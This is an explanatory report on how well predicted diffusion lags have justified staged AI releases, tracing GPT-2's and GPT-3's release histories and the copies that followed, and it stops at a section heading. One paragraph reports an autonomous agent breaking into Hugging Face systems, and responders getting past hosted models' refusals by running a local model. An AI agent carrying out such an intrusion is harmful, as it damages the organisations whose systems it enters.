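# How reliable predicted diffusion lags have been as a reason for staged AI releases

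## What a diffusion lag is and how it justifies holding a model back

A diffusion lag is the time from when an AI capability is announced until someone other than its first developer has a model that matches it. Developers sometimes cite an expected lag as a reason to delay a release or restrict who may use a model, arguing that society can use the months before others offer the same capability to prepare against misuse. The practice first became widely known with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in steps during 2019. It was still in use in 2026, when Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both decisions relied on predictions about other developers' progress, which can be compared with what happened later.

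### Weights, services and staged release

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The largest version of GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion of them. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it on new material and remove the refusals its developer built in. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and nobody can recall the copies once they have been downloaded.

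The alternative is to offer access through a service. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through a website or, from their own software, through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats this as the main distinction, because a developer can moderate a service continuously but permanently gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights. Even when the weights are published, people who can download them cannot always run the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) draws this distinction using Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, recommending at least 64 specialised processors to run it.

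Staged release means making a model available in steps, with time between them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places it near the closed end of a scale from fully closed to fully open systems. Solaiman describes the intervals as time to research harms and monitor malicious actors. There is no standard interval, but Solaiman estimates that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

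A developer can stage a release by model size or by user group. OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 first because larger models tended to write better text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that findings from the smaller versions informed decisions about the larger ones. A developer who stages by user group starts with a few selected customers and then gives more people access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) argues that a fault does less damage while few people have access, and that the developer can still update or shut down every copy. In cybersecurity, defenders may get the model before the public does.

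In the remaining form of staged release, the stages differ in their safeguards. A developer offers the model through an API with filters and monitoring, trains it further for safety, and only then relaxes the restrictions or publishes the weights. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists several of these steps as examples of safety measures: API access for vetted users, gradual expansion guided by monitoring, and withholding the weights at first. The chapter is part of a voluntary code of July 2025 for developers subject to the EU's AI Act. Selective access is weaker when the selected users receive the weights themselves. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Llama appeared online a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request.

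### The argument from lag to delay

The argument has four steps:

1. A new model has a capability that some people would use to cause harm.
2. Others will reach the same capability, but only after some lag.
3. During the lag, defenders can put protections in place.
4. Holding the model back for that time therefore reduces the harm.

A good deal of evidence supports the second step. Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper as chips improve and training methods become more efficient. According to Pilz and colleagues, an image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new capability first, and smaller developers follow. Others can also get the capability sooner by stealing the weights, buying access through an intermediary, or using distillation, which means training a model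 on the outputs of a stronger one. The fastest route sets the lag, so a forecast that considers only independent development will tend to overestimate it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, during which society can prepare. Preparation need not involve AI, and Toner's examples include stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and helping infrastructure operators rework their security. The buffer grows if wide availability comes later or if people foresee the capability earlier, since they can start preparing once the forecast is clear. Toner adds that the buffer may still be too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make.

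Most of the difficulty lies in the third step, because defence usually takes longer than attack. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write and test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) used game theory to model this race. They found that giving both sides the same AI model on the same day does not help defenders and can leave them worse off, but giving it to defenders first does help them.

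Preparation time varies greatly by field. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw has long told the software's maker first and the public later, commonly after 90 days. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against applying this practice to AI without checking that it fits. It suits software because a patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and spreads by automatic update. Their counterexamples are a new virus, which may resist vaccination as HIV has, and a method published in 2003 for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary one, where the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. A long lag helps little when there is no affordable defence to prepare.

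So the argument fails if the lag is shorter than the preparation. Commey states the condition exactly: defenders must finish deploying their protection before attackers obtain an adequate substitute for the withheld model, and also before the scheduled public release. Suppose deployment and substitution each happen at a constant average rate, μ and λ times a year. The chance that a window of τ years gives defenders a real head start is then

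μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time. An endless window would do hardly better, because the formula's first factor is one in nine. If defenders instead need about five months (μ = 2.5) and attackers need a little over a year (λ = 0.95), a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time and a three-month window about 42%. These rates are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones, and actual lags need not follow a constant rate.

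The case for holding a model back also fails if nobody prepares during the lag. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why known defences are not put in place: the people who would have to act may not know about the risk, institutions may lack the money or skill, and countries may not coordinate. The harms of smoking were widely understood for decades before measures were taken that reduced it. A lag of six months or a year is short by comparison, and a developer that withholds a model without telling anyone what to prepare for has mostly postponed the problem.

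Holding a model back delays only those who have no other way to get the capability. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal, distil or buy a substitute, while a small hospital's security team cannot, so withholding may slow defenders more than the attackers it targets. Commey describes an incident in July 2026 in which an autonomous agent broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The response team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines. This is a single incident, and it concerns safeguards on hosted models more than delayed release. Delay does hold back casual attackers with few skills and no substitute, and the case for it is strongest where they are the main worry.

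The lag also depends partly on developers' own choices. A developer who expects a competitor to publish soon may conclude that its own restraint is pointless. If every developer reasons this way, the lag is short for all of them. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers disregard whether others are expected to publish and instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is sensible advice, but it gives no estimate of how long the lag will be if others ignore it.

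### Three lags from one model

"Others will have it" can refer to different events, each with its own lag. The **rival lag** is the time until another developer has an equivalent model, released or not. The **access lag** is the time until the public can use an equivalent model through a service. The **open-weight lag** is the time until anyone can download an equivalent model and run it. The following invented timeline shows how much these lags can differ.

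| Date | Event | Months from announcement | Months from end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A developer finishes training a model | – | 0 |
| 1 March | It announces the model and withholds it | 0 | 2 |
| 1 June | A competitor completes an equivalent and keeps it internal | 3 (rival lag) | 5 |
| 1 November | Another company sells access to an equivalent | 8 (access lag) | 10 |
| 1 May, next year | An equivalent appears for download | 14 (open-weight lag) | 16 |

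If the developer had said in March that others were "about eight months behind", that forecast would have been exactly right for public access, five months too long for the competitor and six months too short for the download. Anyone could later defend or attack it by choosing which event to count.

Real cases show the same spread. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* dates DeepMind's Gopher, a better model than OpenAI's GPT-3, to seven months after GPT-3's publication, and an open-source model as good as GPT-3 to 23 months after. Solaiman classes Gopher as fully closed, so ordinary users gained no access at the earlier date. Rival lags are also the hardest to observe, since a competitor may not disclose what it has. A developer who publishes weights on the day of announcement can end all three lags at once.

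Which lag matters depends on the feared misuse. For a contest between governments, it may be the rival lag. For spam or simple fraud, it may be the lag until a cheap service is available, although the service's operator can still cut users off. For attackers who need to remove safeguards or work unobserved, it is the open-weight lag. The end of that lag is also the closest match to the end of Toner's adaptation buffer.

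All three differ slightly from the distance between two developers today. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how countries might verify limits on AI development, separates calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, from catch-up time, how many months the leader could halt and still be ahead. A follower at the leader's level of six months ago will need another six months to catch up only if it progresses at the leader's pace. It may need less if it can learn from the leader's work, or more if it is short of computing power. A release window, the period for which a developer or government holds a model back or restricts who can use it, depends on catch-up time.

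### Where the clock starts and what counts as equivalent

The lags in the following sections run from the announcement of a model unless the text gives another starting point. The announcement is public, and it is when outside defenders learn that they need to prepare and rivals learn what is possible. Counting from the end of training, when the capability first exists, would better show how far ahead a developer was, but developers seldom publish that date. Counting from the announcement makes the lags shorter by however long the developer spent on private testing, which was two months in the invented case. If a rival already had an equivalent model on announcement day, the lag is zero. A developer also may not know at announcement everything its model can do, and Pilz and colleagues expect some dangerous capabilities to be discovered only after wide release.

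The end point of the lag depends on what counts as an equivalent model, and a stricter test makes the lag longer. Here, a model is equivalent if it matches the withheld model on the capability that was the reason for withholding it. If the worry was computer intrusion, a competitor that is only better at writing poetry does not count. Commey makes a similar, narrow restriction, noting that a model may substitute for another in finding software flaws and still be worse at carrying out a whole intrusion unaided.

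Researchers often have to use a proxy for whether two models are equally capable. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* defines a "GPT-3-like" model partly by the amount of computation used to train it, at least 10^23 operations, and acknowledges that this is a flawed proxy because a developer can waste any amount of computation. Scores on a shared test are a better proxy, but a model can match another on a test and still do worse at the task an attacker cares about. Dates of equivalence are therefore often approximate, and an error of a month or two in a forecast may be due as much to the proxy as to the forecaster's judgment.

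### Explicit and implied forecasts

A lag forecast is a prediction of how long a diffusion lag will be. It is explicit if it gives a duration, such as "within a year", and implied if it is only a claim that withholding will buy time. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-2 was implied. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the staged release had been useful in "allowing others time to adapt and react", and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, likewise describes a hope to "buy time". Neither gives the number of months others would need to catch up.

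This report attributes a predicted lag in months only to developers who stated one. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 nine months after announcing the model, and a reader could mistake that wait for OpenAI's estimate of the lag. An implied forecast can still be wrong, for instance if an equivalent model appears before anyone has had time to act, but nobody can say by how many months it was off.

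Some forecasts remain unresolved because the deadline has not passed or the event has not happened. They are still informative, because if no equivalent has appeared eight months after an announcement, the lag is at least eight months. Excluding them would bias the record towards short lags, since those resolve first.

The cases run from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview. In each, a developer publicly restricted a model for fear of misuse, or warned of a dangerous capability that others might soon reach, and public records allow at least a rough date for an equivalent. The cases are few and not a random sample. A developer that quietly shelves a model leaves no forecast to check, and outsiders may never learn that the model existed. Commey examines five releases chosen for their variety and declines to estimate from them how fast capabilities spread in general.

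## GPT-2, 2019: nine months of staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. A 355-million version followed in May, a 774-million version on 20 August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. (Older accounts give the two smallest versions 117 and 345 million parameters, the figures OpenAI used at first.)

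GPT-2 continues a user's text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In the best-known sample, it turned a user's two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a fluent news report. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI estimated that about half of the samples on familiar topics were reasonable. It feared that people would use the model for misleading news articles, impersonation, phishing and fake social media posts.

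In its February post, OpenAI called the decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and said it would discuss it again in six months, but did not promise a later release. It first used the term "staged release" in the May update. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews, mostly with AI researchers, to reconstruct how the company made the decision. A senior employee recalled people urging OpenAI not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related model design and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff concluded that others were about to reach the same capability and that OpenAI should speak first. They also wanted to get the field used to cautious publication before it had anything really dangerous to publish.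 OpenAI therefore withheld GPT-2 only partly to buy time, and did so believing that at least one rival was close behind.

### What people predicted

OpenAI's forecast of the open-weight lag was implicit. The company knew that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it, but believed its strategy would initially limit who did so and leave more time for discussion. In the May update, OpenAI listed "the likelihood and timing of future replication and publication by others" among the factors it had weighed, and said it remained uncertain about some of them. It published the 355-million-parameter version partly because it judged that many groups could already train something similar.

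Outsiders were more willing to give numbers. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, predicted that another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to replicate the model. Howard estimated the cost from GPT-2's predecessor, which took a month to train on eight graphics processors (GPUs). A model with ten times the parameters would need about 80 GPUs for a month. Renting ten eight-GPU servers at about $5,300 each would cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Buying one eight-GPU machine would cost about $20,000, but training would take ten months.

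An assistant professor at New York University, whom Shevlane quotes from press coverage, was confident that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results "within a month or two". This was an estimate of how long the work would take, while Howard was predicting when a copy would exist. Neither said when the public would be able to download one. Hugh Zhang gave a vaguer estimate in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in The Gradient. He expected others to replicate any discovery "in a matter of years, if not months". Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible for some models and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date, which it did not do.

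### The copies

Several groups built models of GPT-2's size or larger before OpenAI published the full version.

| Date in 2019 | Model and developer | Parameters | Full-size weights open to download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Grover, University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | similar to full GPT-2 | Not until September |
| June | Connor Leahy's copy | 1.5 billion | No |
| June | A model for detection research, Facebook and Harvard | 1.4 billion | No |
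| August | Megatron, NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | No, training code only |
| 22 August | OpenGPT-2, Brown University | 1.5 billion | Yes |
| September | CTRL, Salesforce | 1.6 billion | Yes |

Grover came first and was probably the better tool for the misuse that worried OpenAI most. Its developers started in April and finished in late May. They trained it on news articles with their headlines and web addresses, so a user could request a story under a chosen headline in the style of a chosen site. In their tests, people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team published its training code and the smaller versions but held back the largest generator. However, the lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that researchers could get the weights by sending an email, and that the only check was a Google search of the sender's name.

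In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had made a copy of the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone gave a good reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours on the project, using a software library and a type of chip that were new to him. He estimated that OpenAI's published code supplied 80% of what he needed.

The copy was much weaker than GPT-2. Leahy compared the two models in *Addendum* (2019) by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On one standard set of Wikipedia articles, the copy scored 43.79 and GPT-2 scored 18.67. On LAMBADA, another standard test, the scores were 109.47 and 8.63. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had already released. The hardware was at least equal to OpenAI's, so the weakness came from unpublished details and mistakes in the training set-up. Zellers thought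 that another month and more data would have fixed most of the problems.

Leahy still believed the copy could be repaired, but did not publish it. On a call, OpenAI's policy head, Jack Clark, and some of GPT-2's developers had explained their worries about disinformation, which left Leahy better informed but still inclined to release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that developers would one day need to be able to delay a release without ridicule, and this was an early chance to establish that custom. Leahy told Shevlane that this argument persuaded him at once. Releasing a working copy that summer would have ended the open-weight lag after four or five months.

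On 20 August OpenAI noted that nobody had yet published a model of the full size, although it had spoken with "more than five groups" that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, both recent Brown graduates, published one. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen et al., 2019) describes how the team adapted Grover's code and rebuilt OpenAI's training text by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They put the weights online with a notebook in which anyone could generate text. According to Shevlane, the model's scores were mostly a little worse than the full GPT-2's and better than those of the 774-million-parameter version, so it counts as a near equivalent.

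Gokaslan and Cohen had written to GPT-2's lead author about their work and received no reply. According to WIRED, OpenAI explained that the researcher "gets a lot of email" and that its policy team was monitoring a separate address. Leahy's case shows that a conversation could change someone's mind, but OpenAI didn't have one with Gokaslan and Cohen until the weights were public.

In September, Salesforce released CTRL, which let users choose the kind of text it produced, such as posts in the style of Reddit's conspiracy-theory forum. This removed one of the remaining reasons for thinking GPT-2 harmless, which was critics' point that it was hard to steer and therefore of little use to a propagandist. Salesforce discussed the release beforehand with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include several AI developers, but not with OpenAI's policy team. The Grover team published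 its largest generator the same month, arguing that this would do little harm now that similar models were public.

The cost estimates agree well. Leahy valued the computing at around $43,000, Gokaslan and colleagues put one training run at about $50,000, and Howard had estimated $50,000 before anyone tried. OpenGPT-2 used about $500,000 of computing in total because its developers trained ten models with different settings and data. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of this was wasted, because the first model turned out to be the best. He thought someone willing to let a single run take more than a month could do it for under $10,000. GPT-3, the following year, was far more expensive to copy.

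### Who paid, and who held back

Google paid for the computing that Leahy and the Brown graduates used. It also supplied computing for Grover and helped Salesforce with CTRL. Leahy had joined a Google programme that gives researchers free use of its cloud, but found the allotted chips too small for GPT-2 and gave up. When the programme's staff asked for feedback, Leahy mentioned the project, and they offered a full "pod", a large cluster of Google's own processors (TPUs).

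Leahy guessed that someone at Google found it all funny. Shevlane prefers Gokaslan's commercial explanation. Developers have to write a large model's training code for one type of chip, and anyone who later builds on their work tends to rent the same type. For a while in 2019, Google's chips were by far the easiest way to train a model like GPT-2, and published copies served as advertising for them. That advantage lasted until August, when NVIDIA, which sells the competing GPUs, released the Megatron code. Google's staff still wanted to avoid bad publicity, so after the attention Leahy had drawn, they asked Gokaslan and Cohen to release their model quietly.

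Howard estimated the price well, but it stopped fewer people than it seemed to. A forecast of the open-weight lag also has to account for who else might gain from a copy and pay for it.

Other companies also held back their models. Hugging Face, which then made a conversational AI product, trained its own GPT-2 model soon after the announcement. In May it said that it would not release a larger one until OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of fake news and doubted that anyone could suppress text generation, but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. NVIDIA withheld Megatron's weights to avoid bad press, according to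 the senior OpenAI employee, and had little reason to release them because the code alone was enough to sell chips.

No agreement bound any of them. The Partnership on AI and OpenAI had brought researchers and managers together at a dinner in March 2019 to discuss whether companies should check research for malicious uses before publishing it, but they could not agree. Shevlane thinks companies found restraint easier than universities did because managers can block a paper and companies employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff who worry about such risks. The pattern is far from perfect, since Salesforce published CTRL, while the Grover team, at a university and a non-profit, held back its best generator for about four months. These companies also lost little by waiting for a release they expected soon, so their patience in 2019 is weak evidence about how long competitors would wait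 if the model were more valuable.

### Four to seven months, by which lag?

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because a malicious actor would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. This judgment is about the **open-weight lag**, which by the strictest count was six months and eight days, from 14 February to the publication of OpenGPT-2. The lower end of Shevlane's range roughly fits Grover, which an attacker with a believable name might have obtained by email from late May onward, and the upper end fits CTRL.

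The **rival lag** was shorter. If the capability in question is writing convincing fake news, the lag lasted at most about three and a half months, until Grover appeared. It may have ended well before that, since OpenAI never published the dates on which the "more than five groups" finished, and a large company with a finished model had no duty to disclose it.

The **access lag** was also at most six months and eight days, because the notebook for OpenGPT-2 went online with the weights. The website Talk to Transformer had let people try GPT-2 since the spring, but only the smaller versions that OpenAI had released.

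Howard's prediction of "at least a couple of months" fits these dates, though a private copy from March or April would refute it. The New York professor was about right on how much work replication would take. The Grover team needed roughly two months, and Leahy, working alone, came fairly close in 200 hours. Four more months passed before anyone could download an equivalent model, because somebody had to decide to start, get the computing power, find the right settings and choose to publish. OpenAI's own expectation was also fairly accurate, since more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August but none had published a full-size model.

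Withholding GPT-2 also shortened the lag somewhat, by giving others a reason to build their own versions. The Brown graduates built their copy partly because they could not get the original for research, and the University of Washington group built Grover after finding OpenAI's terms of access too narrow. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had made copying GPT-2 more attractive by turning it into a myth. Giving researchers more access might have lengthened the lag.

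The last eleven weeks are the hardest to justify as a way to delay access, because from 22 August anyone could download a near equivalent from Brown. OpenAI still held the full model until November. It acknowledged that larger models had appeared in the meantime, and said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release. By August, six months into the staged release, OpenAI's own 774-million-parameter version had also made most of the feared capability public, as measured by how credible its text was. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, the full model averaged 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07.

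### What the time was used for

Much of the effort went into detecting machine-written text. In May OpenAI published samples from all four versions, about 250,000 for each version and setting, so that researchers could train detectors without having the larger models. In August it reported detector accuracy in the low to mid-90s per cent, and by November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI thought a working system would need between 99.9% and 99.99%. On a site where people write a million posts a day, a detector that is wrong about 5% of them would mislabel 50,000 as machine-written every day, and one that is wrong about 0.1% would mislabel 1,000. Accuracy fell further when the text generator was trained on new material.

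Four outside institutions studied the larger models under contract. Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre trained GPT-2 further on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and produced usable synthetic propaganda. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked on text from versions of GPT-2 with further training.

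The third task was watching for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers by skill: amateurs, people able to program a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those that work for states. They monitored forums with a history of disinformation and found some discussion of using GPT-2, but no code for doing so. The discussion had declined by mid-May. This is decent evidence about the first two groups but little evidence about the third, whose members do not plan on public forums. The researchers also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

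These results informed OpenAI's decisions. For example, the small gap in credibility between the two largest versions made the company more willing to publish the last one. But OpenAI had few people for the job, and each partnership took long negotiation. In April a member of its policy team had warned a colleague that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to decide well. Most of the work also produced knowledge rather than protection. Zellers conceded to Shevlane that a detector helps only if a website runs it and its users accept the result.

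The feared wave of fake text did not arrive that year. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) excerpts a retrospective essay in which Clark, by then at Anthropic, compared the episode to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the date right. The same problem applies to forecasts of harm and forecasts of diffusion lag, and a developer planning a staged release needs both.

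### Whether withholding slowed the defence

Many researchers thought OpenAI's policy had the opposite of its intended effect. In the first week, Anima Anandkumar, a research director at NVIDIA, said at a panel discussion covered by VentureBeat that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious copying. Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the policy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools available for recognising their own output. Howard had raised the same problem in February, arguing that a foreign power could afford $100,000 for a disinformation campaign but most of the people who might defend against it could not afford that much. Howard still welcomed the extra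 time to prepare, and ended undecided.

OpenAI offered Zellers's group at the University of Washington a demonstration of the second- or third-largest model, but without the weights or control over how it selected words. OpenAI's method chose only among the most probable next words, which leaves a regular pattern that a detector finds easily. The group wanted to test itself against text that was harder to detect, so it built Grover and a set of detectors, which it published in every size. Zellers told Shevlane that the biggest danger was keeping such models from researchers, since attackers would eventually build better ones and find the defenders unprepared.

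OpenAI had several answers. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help a great deal with detection but did not know how somebody might use a text generator to topple a government in East Africa, and that the company was consulting people who did know. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, also of OpenAI, said in February that they were not confident the model's good uses would outweigh the bad ones. Clark defended the release to MIT Technology Review as practice, saying that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create the first. That defence does not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous or on the lag being long. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, partly accepted it, saying that the staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy but was valuable as a precedent.

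The critics had a good case on detection, and OpenAI partly conceded it. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said one purpose of the release was to improve detection of GPT-2's output, and it reported that detectors became more accurate and robust after training on text from larger models. But the sample collection had been available since May, and the Grover team built its detectors in two months without GPT-2's weights. Researchers who had neither a partnership with OpenAI nor free computing from Google lost more time, though nobody has measured how much.

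The dispute was more about who should have early access than about publishing. Shevlane asked Zellers why releasing a generator with a detector was any safer than giving the public a thousand machine guns and a thousand bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that nobody should give everyone machine guns, but thought researchers should be able to open one up and study it. OpenAI named four partner institutions in its six-month report. A larger programme for vetted researchers would have met much of the demand for research access, with some risk of a leak.

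The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that no finite period of secrecy would reduce the risk, because no vendor can patch the public's willingness to believe what it reads the way a software company patches a flaw. This goes too far, since OpenAI and others did produce detectors and sample collections while they waited. But there was a related gap in the plan. OpenAI chose its dates by weighing demand, signs of misuse and other developers' progress, and never named a defence that had to be in place before the next version came out.

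## GPT-3, 2020: access through a paid service

OpenAI announced GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, fifteen months after GPT-2. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2, and could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI published a paper describing the design and training settings, but did not release the weights, training code or dataset. Two weeks later it opened an API. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), the API began as a free two-month private beta.

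OpenAI (2020) said selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. It also argued that the models needed so much hardware and expertise that few besides large companies could have used the weights, and that an API would let it respond to misuse. Customers had to pass a review before launching an application, and OpenAI said it would cut off applications used for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigning).

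OpenAI released GPT-3 in stages by user group, with no final stage in which the weights would become public. It planned to broaden access over time but did not say how long it expected to be the only supplier, leaving its forecast implicit. In Shevlane's account, the strategy was based on the assumption that the high cost of computing would make the model itself the hardest thing for a malicious actor to recreate. Some researchers thought OpenAI was guarding the wrong thing, because its papers showed how much a developer could gain just by training a larger model on more data.

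Nobody seems to have published a forecast of the lag in months, as Howard had for GPT-2. The nearest thing is a 2022 reconstruction by Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities study of how such models spread. Cottier estimated when a well-informed observer in early 2020 would have expected a model of GPT-3's scale. Extrapolating the average growth in training computation gave June 2022. Adjusting for the largest models, which often used about ten times the average, gave July 2020. A comment from one researcher suggested May 2021. Cottier's weighted average was 11 months after the real announcement, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. Half the weight comes from reading a chart by eye, with hindsight, so this is a rough guide to what people might have predicted.

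### Seven months, twenty-three months and other answers

Cottier studied nine language models in detail, including GPT-3. To count as "GPT-3-like", a model had to be dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every word, and had to learn by predicting text. It also needed a suitable amount of data for its size and at least 10^23 training operations (GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10^23). Seven of the nine models qualified, and a broader survey up to September 2022 found 13. Cottier's test for a replication was stricter and required the same architecture and scores within 2% of the original's. The project took about 500 hours and drew on interviews or emails with some 30 experts, but many of its estimates span a factor of ten.

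The table lists the models that matter most for the lag, plus GPT-J, which is relevant to what counts as equivalent to GPT-3. Several training dates are estimates.

| Model and developer | Finished training | Announced | Compared with the full GPT-3 | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better | Nobody outside |
| HyperClova, Naver (South Korea) | By May 2021 | May 2021 | Perhaps equal | Nobody outside |
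| GPT-J, EleutherAI | By June 2021 | June 2021 | Worse | Anyone |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo, AI21 | June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar | Nobody outside |
| PaLM, Google | November 2021 | April 2022 | Much better | Nobody outside |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | Worse | Anyone |
| OPT-175B, Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | Close on tests, probably worse in use | Approved researchers |
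| BLOOM, BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | Probably worse | Anyone |
| GLM-130B, Tsinghua University and Zhipu | By August 2022 | August 2022 | Probably better | Approved applicants |

The **rival lag** was seven months, ending when DeepMind finished Gopher. The public learned of Gopher a year later, so anyone relying on announcements in mid-2021 would have greatly overestimated how secure OpenAI's lead was. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have had the paper ready nine months sooner. Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, said DeepMind withheld the weights and code to limit the spread of things that could cause harm without further alignment. Cottier suspects DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason.

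OpenAI had also waited to publish. Cottier's low-confidence guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019 and that the paper could have appeared four months earlier. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper for months while worrying that someone else would publish first. DeepMind was about 14 months behind, counting from the end of training.

The access lag was 14 to 15 months. It ended in August 2021, when AI21 opened a service for Jurassic-1-Jumbo with a free tier for anyone who signed up. AI21 had followed OpenAI's schedule for GPT-2 out of respect, but it was now selling a competing product.

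The **open-weight lag** is harder to determine. Cottier's main figure of 23 months runs to Meta's release of OPT-175B, but Meta gave those weights only to researchers who applied and could show relevant publications. Cottier's companion post, *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, estimates that about 1,000 people were eligible (range 200 to 3,000). BigScience, an open collaboration, released BLOOM, the first model of this size that anyone could download, in July 2022, about 26 months after GPT-3's announcement.

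It is also doubtful whether OPT-175B or BLOOM matched GPT-3. *OPT* (2022) described Meta's OPT-175B as "comparable" to GPT-3, and it averaged about two percentage points lower on 14 tests. People who used both models often found OPT-175B much worse than those results suggest. When readers pointed this out, Cottier replied that a new study would probably not class OPT-175B as a successful replication, and in January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall.

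On 15 November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could immediately download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3. By the stricter standard, that makes the lag at least 29 months. It most likely ended after 33 months, when Meta's Llama leaked in March 2023. Meta reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama beat GPT-3 on most standard tests.

A looser standard gives a much shorter lag. GPT-3 came in several sizes, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, performed about as well as the 6.7-billion version. Measured against that version, the open-weight lag was about 12 months. Which version to measure against depends on the feared misuse. A spammer who needed passable text in bulk might have managed with GPT-J, while someone who wanted working computer code from a brief description would have been worse off without the full model. The misuse OpenAI named in 2020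 was mostly bulk text, so a lag of between 12 and 26 months seems reasonable.

### Why the copies took longer than GPT-2's

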